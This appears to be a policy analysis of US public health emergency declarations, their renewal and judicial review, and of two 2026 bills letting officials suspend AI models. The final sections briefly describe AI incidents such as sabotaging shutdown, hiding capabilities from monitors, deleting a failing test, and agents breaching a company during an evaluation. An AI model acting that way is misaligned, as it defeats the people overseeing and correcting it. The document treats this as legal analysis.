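A case count would be a poor threshold for a declaration. Johnson declared an emergency in 2009 after 20 cases of H1N1, while HHS did not declare one after 70 cases of bird flu. Both decisions are defensible, because H1N1 was already spreading between people and could have infected millions within weeks. If bird flu began to spread that way, HHS would have a strong reason to declare an emergency after the first few cases.

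A declaration would also have done little about cattle, the main source of infection, because the Department of Agriculture regulates their health. The department did not order nationwide testing of milk until December 2024, more than eight months after it found the virus in dairy herds. Health officials could prepare for a human outbreak without a declaration, as HHS did when it broadened its EUA determination for flu in July 2024.

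### Who pays for a declaration at the wrong time?

An official who declares an emergency can act too early, on a threat that turns out to be minor, or too late, after people have suffered harm that the government could have prevented. The right moment depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is serious, *C* the cost of a needless declaration, and *L* the harm that results from failing to declare when the threat is serious. Declaring has the lower expected cost when

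*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a missed emergency would do 99 times as much harm as a needless declaration, the official should declare an emergency whenever the chance of one is above 1 percent. This is the best argument for Johnson's decision on H1N1. His declaration did little harm, and without it the FDA could not have authorized tests for a virus that might have been far deadlier.

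But *L* includes only the harm that the declaration would prevent. Some critics in 2022 seemed to count everything that was going wrong with the mpox response, when a declaration would mainly have brought better data, some extra staff and a little more freedom to spend. It was still worth making earlier because its drawbacks were so small, but it would have helped patients much less than these critics suggested.

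A late response usually harms the people most at risk from the disease. For Zika in 2016, they were pregnant women in Puerto Rico and their babies, and for mpox in 2022, they were mostly men who have sex with men. The harm from acting too early is usually spread more widely. Taxpayers may buy vaccines that nobody uses, and people may take the next warning less seriously.

A Secretary who worries about his reputation may also delay a declaration longer than patients would want. If he acts early and the outbreak stays small, critics can call it an overreaction, even if acting early kept it small. Waiting until people are dying avoids that criticism, because nobody will then doubt that the emergency is real.

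A mistaken order to suspend an AI model would cost the developer revenue and could cut off hospitals or businesses that relied on the model, so *C* would be much larger than for a Section 319 declaration. If a missed danger would do only four times as much harm as a mistaken order, the official should be more than 20 percent sure of the danger before issuing the order. For a catastrophe that could kill thousands of people, the required probability would be far lower, provided that suspending that one model would prevent it.

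## Can a slow-building crisis be declared an emergency?

The HHS Secretary can declare an emergency for a crisis that has been building for years, because Section 319 does not require a sudden event. The main example is the opioid crisis, which acting Secretary Eric Hargan declared a public health emergency on 26 October 2017. Opioids, which include prescription painkillers, heroin and the very potent synthetic drug fentanyl, killed more than 42,000 Americans in 2016. Few people doubted that the crisis was serious, but it was less clear what emergency powers could do about it.

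### A narrower declaration than Trump promised

President Trump set up a commission on drug addiction in March 2017. On 31 July it recommended that he declare a national emergency (Hodge 2019, *Opioid Public Health Emergencies*). Trump told reporters on 10 August, "I'm saying officially right now: It is an emergency." But WWNO (2017) pointed out that he had not made a formal declaration, so he had gained no legal powers.

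Seventy-seven days later, Trump instead directed Hargan to make a declaration under Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, one of the two laws the commission had suggested using. The other was the Stafford Act.

Hargan's declaration made it easier for HHS to hire temporary staff, collect information and relax some rules on prescribing. Without a presidential declaration as well, it could not support Section 1135 waivers or open FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund. Some critics wanted a full national emergency to free up more resources, according to an American Bar Association article. They may have expected too much, because a declaration under the National Emergencies Act does not open FEMA's fund. Becker's Hospital Review wrongly described a national emergency as a Stafford Act declaration.

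The waivers would probably have added little, because they mainly suit hospitals in a disaster, and people with opioid addiction often need treatment for months or years. The lack of money was a bigger limitation. The Public Health Emergency Fund was almost empty, and HHS did not ask Congress to refill it for the opioid crisis.

### Three powers out of 17

HHS had used only three of the 17 available powers by July 2018, according to GAO's *Opioid Crisis* (2018). GAO's list is slightly longer than the 16 sections Elsea and colleagues counted, partly because it includes powers in Section 319 itself.

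HHS used the paperwork waiver to survey more than 13,000 health care providers about how often they prescribed buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, and what stopped them from prescribing it more. The survey went out in March 2018 without the usual White House review, and more than 5,000 providers had replied by April.

HHS also waived public notice for two state Medicaid projects on addiction treatment, in Louisiana and New Hampshire. Medicaid officials must normally take public comments for 30 days and wait at least 45 days before deciding on such a project. The waiver saved only weeks, and the public lost a chance to object.

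The third power is a duty that requires the National Institutes of Health, during a public health emergency, to speed up support for research on the disease and share what it learns. In December 2017, it announced faster funding procedures for work on addiction medicines. GAO notes that this duty can apply without a Section 319 declaration, so the declaration may have been needed only for the survey and the two Medicaid projects.

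Officials gave these reasons for not using the other 14 powers:

| Reason | Powers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant, or better suited to a short emergency or damaged buildings | 5 | Sending federal medical teams |
| No state or other eligible body asked | 3 | Moving federally funded health workers |
| Other laws could do the job | 3 | Hiring temporary staff |
| Risk that more drugs would be diverted for misuse | 2 | Relaxing drug-tracing rules |
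| Depended on the emergency fund | 1 | Giving supplies in place of grant money |
| Legal conditions not met | 1 | Changing what Medicare pays for a drug |

The rows add up to 15 because officials gave two reasons for not relaxing the limits on prescribing by telemedicine.

Most of these reasons are sensible. Relaxing the tracing of medicines would have made no sense during a crisis that partly involved diverted painkillers. The government could also help in other ways. In July 2018, the Department of Labor announced more than $22 million for six states through a separate grant program for communities affected by opioids. But if officials had good reasons not to use most of the powers, they had less reason to keep declaring an emergency.

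### Prescribing rules changed under other laws

HHS seems to have found few new uses for the declaration after 2018. When Secretary Kennedy renewed it in March 2025, MHA's *HHS Renews Ongoing Opioid Crisis PHE* listed the same three uses: collecting information, speeding up treatment projects and supporting research. ASPR also claims the renewals help HHS prepare for a mass-casualty attack with opioids, but does not name the powers this would require.

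The declaration could have removed one important obstacle to treatment. Doctors generally had to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug such as buprenorphine. The Secretary could waive this rule during a public health emergency if the Attorney General agreed. In 2018 HHS officials declined to waive it because they thought other exceptions were enough and worried about misuse and the quality of care.

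In March 2020, officials relaxed a rule so that patients could start buprenorphine without visiting a clinic. They relied on the COVID-19 declaration to do this, although the opioid declaration had been in force for more than two years.

Other important changes came through ordinary law. In December 2022 Congress ended the requirement that doctors get special permission to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. In March 2023 the FDA approved the first over-the-counter version of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

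### Thirty-five renewals

By 17 August 2026, health secretaries under Presidents Trump and Biden had renewed the opioid declaration 35 times. The latest renewal on ASPR's list at that time was dated 4 June and would have expired by mid-September unless Kennedy extended it. It is unclear whether he did. Even without another renewal, the opioid emergency is the longest public health emergency in US history.

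HHS had clear evidence for the early renewals. In April 2018 its agency for addiction and mental health, SAMHSA, recommended a renewal because deaths were still rising. It also noted that emergency department visits for opioid overdoses had risen almost 30 percent between the third quarters of 2016 and 2017.

SAMHSA also gave a weaker reason, that a renewal would give HHS more time to consider how it might use the powers. HHS had already had six months to do that, and not yet knowing how to use the powers is a poor reason to extend them.

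By July 2018 HHS was citing only the "continued consequences" of the crisis. Kennedy (2026) renewed the declaration in March 2026 with a single sentence that used the same phrase and included no figures.

The number of deaths changed greatly in the meantime. The table gives the CDC's figures for overdose deaths from all drugs, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 70,000 |
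| 2018 | 67,000 |
| 2019 | 71,000 |
| 2020 | 92,000 |
| 2021 | 107,000 |
| 2022 | 108,000 |
| 2023 | 105,000 |
| 2024 | 79,000 |

In November 2026 the White House announced that annual overdose deaths had fallen by about 41.5 percent, or nearly 50,000, from their peak, according to WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026). That implies a current annual total somewhat under 70,000, close to the number when Hargan made the declaration.

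### Why the deaths cannot settle the question

These figures don't show whether the declaration worked. Deaths rose by more than half in its first five years and have fallen since 2023, but the declaration was in force throughout. It also covered the whole country, so researchers have no similar group of states without it to use as a comparison.

Many other things changed over the same period. Fentanyl spread, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted daily life and health care. Experts told WGCU that the Biden administration had helped by widening access to health care and naloxone, and by making a deal with China to disrupt the supply of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

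The White House credited Trump's border security and attacks on drug gangs with the fall in overdose deaths, and claimed that most of it had come in the previous 18 months. But deaths had been falling for at least 39 months, and were already down by about a third when Biden left office. Nabarun Dasgupta, a drug researcher at the University of North Carolina, said the decline had begun in some regions and groups as early as 2021. The 2017 national declaration cannot easily explain why deaths started to fall at different times in different places.

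Even the effect of naloxone is uncertain. HealthDay's *Nonfatal OD Activations, Naloxone Administration Dropped After May 2023* (2026) describes a study of records from 5,324 ambulance and other emergency medical agencies. After May 2023, emergency calls for nonfatal opioid overdoses were 32.7 percent lower than projected, and naloxone use was 21.3 percent lower than projected.

If naloxone were only saving more of the people who overdosed, nonfatal overdoses should not have fallen so much. The study suggests that fewer people were overdosing, though it would miss people whose friends revived them without calling an ambulance. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, concluded that "we have to look to other causes".

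Officials seem to give the declaration little credit. In November 2026, HHS attributed the progress on opioid deaths to measures such as tighter border control and the SUPPORT Act, a 2018 law on opioids. The list in Progreso Hispano News' *Muertes por opioides registran su nivel más bajo en casi una década* (2026) does not include the emergency declaration.

How HHS used the powers is more informative. A survey and slightly faster decisions on two Medicaid projects may have helped some patients, but they could hardly have raised or lowered national deaths by tens of thousands.

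### Does an emergency lose its meaning after nine years?

Critics of the opioid declaration argue that emergency law is for sudden events, when officials cannot wait for Congress or ordinary rules. The American Bar Association article reports that some experts questioned calling a long, complex epidemic an emergency. In the nine years since the declaration, Congress has had time to pass several laws, and it passed the SUPPORT Act within the first year.

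The record largely supports the critics. HHS's own officials judged five of the powers irrelevant, mainly because they were suited to short emergencies or damaged buildings. Ehley wrote in *Trump administration extending opioid emergency declaration* (January 2018) that the administration had accomplished little under the declaration in its first three months. Later renewals gave the public little reason to think this had changed.

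The declaration also stopped being a sign of whether the crisis was getting better or worse, because HHS renewed it when deaths were rising, at their peak and falling fast. No Secretary seems to have set a level of deaths, or any other condition, for ending the emergency. That makes it hard to end even when things improve, because a Secretary who lets it lapse could appear to be giving up on people who are still dying.

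Requiring renewal does little to limit an emergency if the official can sign the same justification each time, as with the presidential emergencies that have lasted for decades.

Careless renewals of an emergency order against an AI model would do more harm than the renewals of the opioid emergency, because each one would keep a company's product off the market. It would also be hard to say when the emergency had ended if the danger came from gradual improvements in many models.

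### Does a declaration help when ordinary law is slow?

Supporters argue that a declaration can help even when a crisis has no clear beginning. The American Bar Association article called the opioid declaration "a purposeful step" that would remove some legal obstacles, improve tracking of the epidemic and help agencies work together. A slow crisis can also kill more people than a sudden one, so it would be strange to deny officials a useful power just because the deaths built up gradually.

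The survey is an example of a removed obstacle, because HHS got answers sooner than the usual review would have allowed. Telemedicine is a better example, because it shows how much an emergency power can change when officials use it. That is a reason to have the power available, but not to renew a declaration for years without using it. Once officials know that a rule is blocking treatment, they can ask Congress or the responsible agency to change it permanently.

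It is harder to judge whether the declaration focused attention on the crisis. SAMHSA officials told GAO that it had led to more action across HHS and underlined the urgency of existing work. That is plausible for the first few months, but the officials worked for HHS, which had made the declaration. In January 2018 a member of Trump's own commission complained that "nothing is actually being done", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

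The evidence from state declarations is slightly better. PBS reported that the declarations drew more public attention to the crisis. In Massachusetts, which had declared an emergency in 2014, the number of people prescribed opioids fell by 24 percent between 2015 and 2017. The state's medical society credited a program that monitors prescriptions.

But doctors elsewhere were also becoming more cautious. Progreso Hispano News reports that opioid prescriptions nationwide had fallen to 45.3 percent of their March 2015 level by March 2026. Much of the decline in Massachusetts might have happened without a declaration. About 2,000 people there still died of overdoses in the year before the medical society's statement.

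The first opioid declaration, in 2017, was therefore defensible as a way to get information quickly and draw attention to a neglected crisis. The case for renewing it was much weaker by the end of 2018, when Congress had passed a major opioid law and HHS had used few of the emergency powers. Secretaries could have made later renewals more credible by listing the powers they were still using, explaining why ordinary law could not replace them, and stating what would have to change for the emergency to end.

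## Can Congress or the courts overturn a health emergency finding?

Congress can end a public health emergency by passing a law, but the President can veto it, and Section 319 gives Congress no quicker way. Courts have little room to overturn the health findings. They have been stricter with binding orders, and in 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the CDC's COVID-19 eviction moratorium.

### Three rules about courts

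People can normally challenge a federal agency's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge may set the decision aside if the agency broke the law, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring important evidence. The Act does not allow a challenge if another statute bars court review or the law commits the decision to the agency's discretion.

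| Decision | What its statute says about courts | What a challenger could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency (Section 319) | Nothing | No emergency exists, the Secretary did not consult anyone, or the decision was arbitrary |
| PREP Act declaration | No federal or state court may review it | The declaration does not cover this product, disease or period, or it violates the Constitution |
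| Emergency use authorization (EUA) | Decisions are "committed to agency discretion" | The decision violates the Constitution, or officials went beyond their legal powers |

Section 319, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, does not mention courts, so the ordinary rules of judicial review apply. HHS made its 2009 determination for the presidential inauguration before anything had happened, so a challenger would have had a decent argument against it. But Congress did not define a public health emergency, and a judge might conclude that there is no legal standard to apply and that the decision is therefore discretionary. It would also be hard to challenge a renewal on the ground that nothing had changed, because the law lets the Secretary renew on the same facts.

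The PREP Act has the strictest wording, denying courts jurisdiction to review "any action by the Secretary" in making or amending a declaration. A patient therefore could not ask a judge to decide whether Andes virus posed a credible risk of an emergency in May 2026.

A judge in an injury lawsuit still has to decide whether the declaration applies. Secretary Kennedy's notice in the Federal Register covered favipiravir only for the lung disease that Andes virus causes. If a doctor had given someone the drug for flu, the patient could argue that the declaration's liability protection did not apply. The patient would have to prove that the doctor gave it for flu, because the law presumes that any use during the period of protection was for the disease in the declaration.

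The EUA clause in the U.S. Code covers actions by the Secretaries of HHS, Defense and Homeland Security, so it applies to finding a threat as well as authorizing a product. Courts could probably still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a dismissed CIA employee could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, because Congress had left dismissals to the director's discretion, but could still argue that his dismissal was unconstitutional.

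A challenger could also argue that an official exceeded his powers by ignoring the criteria for an emergency use authorization (EUA), such as the rule that no adequate alternative is available. That argument is less certain, because Congress put the discretion clause in the same section as the criteria.

### Who can sue over an authorization?

A challenger also needs standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. The challenger must have suffered, or be about to suffer, an injury that the defendant probably caused and a court could probably remedy. In *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a doctors' group failed this test.

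The group wanted the FDA to release hydroxychloroquine from the national stockpile for people who were not hospitalized, including those who had not caught COVID-19. It argued that the FDA's limits violated the Administrative Procedure Act and the right to equal protection. It also claimed the limits restricted freedom of association, because the drug would help people meet in groups during the pandemic.

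The court pointed out that the authorization restricted only the stockpile. Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine from ordinary supplies, which the group described in its complaint as plentiful. The group also feared that state medical boards would discipline its members, but it did not identify a board that had threatened to. It had also sued the FDA instead of a board. The judges upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether the authorization was lawful.

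The judges suggested that the result would have been different if the FDA had threatened to punish doctors for prescribing the drug outside its limits. Such a threat "might well create" an injury, provided that enforcement was imminent enough. A decision that only makes a drug available rarely injures anyone in this legal sense, while an order backed by a penalty usually does. The severity of a measure can therefore determine whether a court hears a case, regardless of the review clause.

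Two of the three judges also doubted that an association with no injury of its own should be able to sue on behalf of its members, though they followed the precedents that allow it. If the Supreme Court shared those doubts, trade groups would find it harder to challenge emergency measures, but a company that had itself received an order would not.

### The eviction moratorium

Landlords had no such trouble in the Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), because the CDC had stopped them from evicting tenants who could not pay. Congress had imposed a narrower ban in March 2020, for homes with certain federal support. After that ban expired in July, the CDC issued its own for rented homes nationwide. Landlords who broke it faced fines of up to $250,000 and up to a year in jail.

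The CDC based its eviction moratorium on Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, the quarantine law, which lists inspection, fumigation and pest control among the measures officials may take. The government argued that evicted tenants might move to another state and take the virus with them.

On 26 August 2021 the Court ruled 6–3 for the landlords. Larkin, in *The Sturm und Drang of the CDC’s Home Eviction Moratorium*, describes the vote as a strong message of displeasure. The majority thought that the measures given as examples in Section 361 all acted directly on the disease, while the link between evictions and infection was much weaker. It also expected Congress to "speak clearly" before an agency used a power of such economic and political importance. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, and between 6 million and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction.

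Justice Breyer, in a dissent that Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined, replied that nobody disputed the CDC's power to quarantine people, which arguably restricts them more than an eviction ban restricts landlords. He also noted that Congress itself had extended the CDC's ban for a month. These are good points, but the majority objected mainly to how indirectly the ban fought the disease. On this reasoning, an order to suspend a dangerous AI model, which would act directly on the danger as quarantine does, would be easier to defend than an order to close every data center that might run a similar model.

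The justices did not question whether COVID-19 was an emergency. The majority called the public's strong interest in fighting the Delta variant "indisputable" but still ruled that the CDC needed permission from Congress. It cited the Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills, which the government had believed was necessary to avert a national catastrophe. A President who relies on an old law to stop an AI model, as Trump has suggested he could do with the Defense Production Act, risks losing in court for the same reason.

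The two cases suggest that judges are more willing to examine a coercive measure than the finding of danger behind it. But neither case involved a direct challenge to a finding, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat one.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, so judges now decide the best reading themselves. HHS could have more trouble defending its view that an emergency can "exist" before a hurricane arrives. The ruling matters less for factual judgments, such as how fast a virus is spreading. It also does not remove the PREP Act's bar on review or give anyone standing to sue.

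### How Congress ended one COVID-19 emergency

The National Emergencies Act lets Congress end an emergency that the President has declared. Under the original 1976 version, the two houses could do this without the President's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not give itself vetoes of this kind, and in 1985 Congress replaced the procedure with the current one, a joint resolution, as Elsea and colleagues explain.

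The Act sets deadlines for committees and votes, which make it harder for leaders to keep a resolution from reaching a vote. It also requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but Congress had never done so under that deadline before 2019.

Congress passed a resolution to end the COVID-19 national emergency. President Biden had opposed ending it before 11 May 2023, but he signed the resolution on 10 April, which ended the emergency that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023).

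The House's separate bill to end the public health emergency did not become law. Section 319 has no procedure to force a Senate vote on such a bill. HHS had renewed the emergency for the thirteenth time in February 2023, only a month after the previous renewal, presumably so that the 90 days would run out in May. The emergency expired on 11 May.

The April resolution probably made little difference to hospitals, because their Section 1135 waivers could rely on a Stafford Act declaration instead of the national emergency, and FEMA did not plan to close its COVID-19 disaster periods until 11 May. The Congressional Research Service warned that it could be hard to predict which measures would stop when a declaration ended, because some also depended on funding, other declarations or an agency's reading of the law.

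Congress can also leave a finding in place and change its consequences. It did this in December 2022, when it separated the extra Medicaid money from the public health emergency. That change probably affected more people than ending the national emergency a month early.

Congress could strengthen its control by requiring emergencies to end after a fixed period unless both houses vote to extend them. A President who wanted to continue an emergency would then have to win a vote, whereas under the present rules opponents may need two-thirds of each house to end one. But a divided Congress could let an emergency lapse while its powers were still needed.

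### When is weak review justified?

The best argument for limiting court review of health findings is speed. If a judge suspended a finding while hearing a case, patients might have to wait for a test or treatment. A full case can also take longer than the emergency measure lasts. For example, the Sixth Circuit ruled in a hydroxychloroquine case almost 15 months after the FDA revoked the drug's authorization.

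Judges also lack the expertise to decide whether 20 cases of a new flu could become a pandemic.

A third argument, that most health findings have mild consequences for the people the government regulates, does not explain the PREP Act. Its declarations take away injured patients' right to sue, a serious loss, yet Congress barred review of them more completely than it did for other health findings. The better explanation is that companies might not supply a product if a judge could later cancel their protection from lawsuits. That concern is reasonable, but the Act leaves injured patients with a poor compensation program and no way to challenge the declaration.

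The main argument against weak review is that a Secretary can keep renewing an emergency without having to defend it, as with the opioid crisis. A court could at least require the Secretary to explain what purpose the emergency still served, though it could not make HHS use the powers well.

Weak review may also reduce public trust in the government. People who lose something because of a finding may be more willing to accept the finding if an independent judge has reviewed the evidence. This effect is hard to measure, though, and a judge who overturned a sound medical decision could also damage trust.

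The argument that a finding has mild consequences no longer holds when the finding stops a company's business. A developer could lose most of its revenue while its model was suspended, and might never recover it. The Supreme Court gave weight to this kind of harm in the eviction case, because landlords had no guarantee of getting their lost rent back.

The need for speed is a good reason to let an order take effect before a hearing, but not to keep the company out of court afterwards. Judges deciding whether to pause a government action during a case already consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a pause, whether a pause would harm others, and what the public interest requires. If the government had good evidence that a model could help someone cause mass deaths, the last two factors would weigh heavily against a pause.

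A right to sue gives much less protection if the courts are slow. A district court ruled against the eviction ban on 5 May 2021 but suspended its own ruling during the appeal, and the Supreme Court did not stop the ban until 113 days later. An AI company could lose its customers in that time, even if it eventually won its case.

The government's expertise is a reason for judges to respect its technical conclusions, but not to accept them without seeing the evidence. Without running its own tests on a model, a court can check whether officials tested the right version, considered the company's reply and chose a measure that would reduce the danger.

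Congress could try to bar courts from reviewing AI orders, as it did for PREP Act declarations. A company subject to an order would then probably argue that the government had taken its property without due process, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The first case would be partly about whether the company could sue at all, and it could take longer than a prompt hearing on the evidence would.

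## What findings would the AI bills of 2026 require?

Two bills from July 2026 would let an official order a company to suspend an AI model. The FRONTIER Act would first require the Secretary of Commerce to find that a model presents an imminent risk of catastrophe, while the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to find that an incident has already occurred.

### What is an imminent catastrophic risk?

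Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release, or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The threshold is the same as in the bill's auditing rules: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, only three kinds of incident count:

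- The model gives someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" would exclude some large harms. Suppose a model carried out thousands of separate thefts that together cost the victims $3 billion. The damage would be three times the threshold, but the Secretary probably could not act, because each theft would fall far below it. An AI harm that built up gradually, as the opioid crisis did, would be hard to fit into this definition.

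The bill requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and sets no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe would be enough.

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may also be weaker than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending". A risk can be present long before any harm is close. If a model could teach almost anyone to make a dangerous virus, the risk would exist from the day of the model's release, even if years passed before anyone tried to make one. A Secretary could rely on that reading, and the developer could reply that it makes "imminent" almost meaningless.

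The Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, although the FDA must make that kind of comparison before it issues an emergency use authorization. He could still consider both, because the bill would permit an order after a finding but not require one.

### From the first warning to a final order

The Secretary could learn of a danger from an auditor or from the developer. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. If the auditor found that poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

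Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would also have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model. These reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Section 8 would then work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary, who has no veto, and makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
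2. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, he explains why in writing and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem after the order.
3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It must identify the model, describe the source of the danger, and state the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.
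4. Within three days, the Secretary sends the order and its basis to four committees of Congress.
5. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request.
6. The Secretary makes the full finding, with written facts and reasons, and issues a final order. If the developer has not asked for a hearing, he can do this as soon as the 10 days are over.
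7. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but only after a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a provisional order as lasting 45 days, but under the bill's text it could end sooner. Suppose the Secretary served an order on 1 March. If the developer asked for a hearing the next day and the Secretary decided on 1 April, the order would lapse on 8 April, seven days after the decision. If the developer instead waited until 11 March to ask and the Secretary decided on 10 April, the order would end on 15 April because of the 45-day limit.

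The government could lose its power over the model if it missed the deadline. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Officials who needed 50 days to finish testing a model might therefore be too late. They could argue that the test results were new facts, but the bill does not make clear whether fresh evidence of the same danger would count.

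The renewal rule is much stricter than the one in Section 319, which lets the HHS Secretary renew an emergency on the same facts. The Commerce Secretary would also have to lift an order once its stated conditions were met or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could request this at any time, and the Commerce Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

### What evidence would the Secretary need?

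A provisional order needs only a stated "preliminary basis". For a final order, the Secretary must set out the facts and his main reasons, which is far more than Section 319 requires for a public health emergency.

The bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if he has published methods that bear on the finding. It does not require him to publish any, so a Secretary who never did could suspend a model without a technical assessment.

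The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. He could redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if he explained why. He would not have to publish provisional orders, so a hospital that relied on a suspended model might wait weeks for an official explanation. Congress would receive one within three days.

### Hearings, courts and penalties

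At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill does not define. He would also have to give the developer all the information he relied on. The bill allows a classified annex in the notices to Congress but makes no express exception for classified intelligence at the hearing, so the Secretary might have to disclose such intelligence to the developer or make his case without it.

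The hearing would not be independent of the Secretary. He could choose the officer who conducts it, and the final decision would be his.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that Section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore be without its model for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence.

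After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have 10 days to set a schedule. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who willfully broke one could also be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 10 years.

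An order suspending a model would normally also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by changing the model slightly. The order would be less useful against a model that people could already download, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them.

Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the President, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to Section 8. President Trump could then no longer rely on the Defense Production Act for that purpose.

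### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Lieu and Moran, would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

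These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down. The FRONTIER Act imposes no similar duty, so a developer might receive an order that it had never practiced carrying out.

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures. A company might first slow the model down or disable one capability, and suspend the whole model only if that failed. It might also move a power plant or hospital that depended on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to consider the risk of any of these steps disrupting critical infrastructure.

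In an emergency, the Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity data, warn users where practicable, and confirm its compliance, which the department would then verify.

### Does anyone have to be harmed first?

Press accounts of the bill suggest that a future danger would be enough to justify action. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the department could act against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm".

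The bill's text is narrower, allowing the Secretary to issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the part of the bill on the shutdown systems that companies must maintain.

An incident is necessary, but it need not have harmed anyone. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
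- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires deaths or damage. The fourth is very broad. If a programmer asks an AI system to fix a fault and it instead deletes the test that revealed the fault, the system has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, so on a literal reading the Secretary could issue an order. The main limit would then be the rule that the order must be proportionate, under which a shutdown would hardly be justified here.

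The bill is also too narrow in one important respect. If a company's own tests showed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, Homeland Security could not order the company to hold the model back, because no incident would have occurred. The Commerce Secretary could act on the same evidence under the FRONTIER Act.

Incidents during "structured testing" do not count either, so OpenAI could argue that the bill excludes the breach of Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke in. The government would have a good reply, because the agents attacked a real company outside the test, but the bill's wording leaves room for dispute. Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

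The breach would raise a different problem under the FRONTIER Act. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm, while the government could act only on large events. The law firm Baker Botts wrote in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents leading AI companies had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could still issue an order, because he must judge what the model might do next, but he would have to explain why a breach that did limited damage showed a risk on that scale.

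### How the two powers compare

| | FRONTIER Act: provisional order | FRONTIER Act: final order | AI Kill Switch Act: order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA |
| Threshold | Preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk | Full finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | Determination that a covered incident has occurred |
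| Evidence | A stated preliminary basis | Written facts and reasons, plus a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods | No stated standard; a report to Congress must cover the determination |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | No limit |
| Review | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; courts hear only constitutional claims | Federal district court, then the D.C. Circuit | Reconsideration within 5 days of a request; D.C. Circuit |

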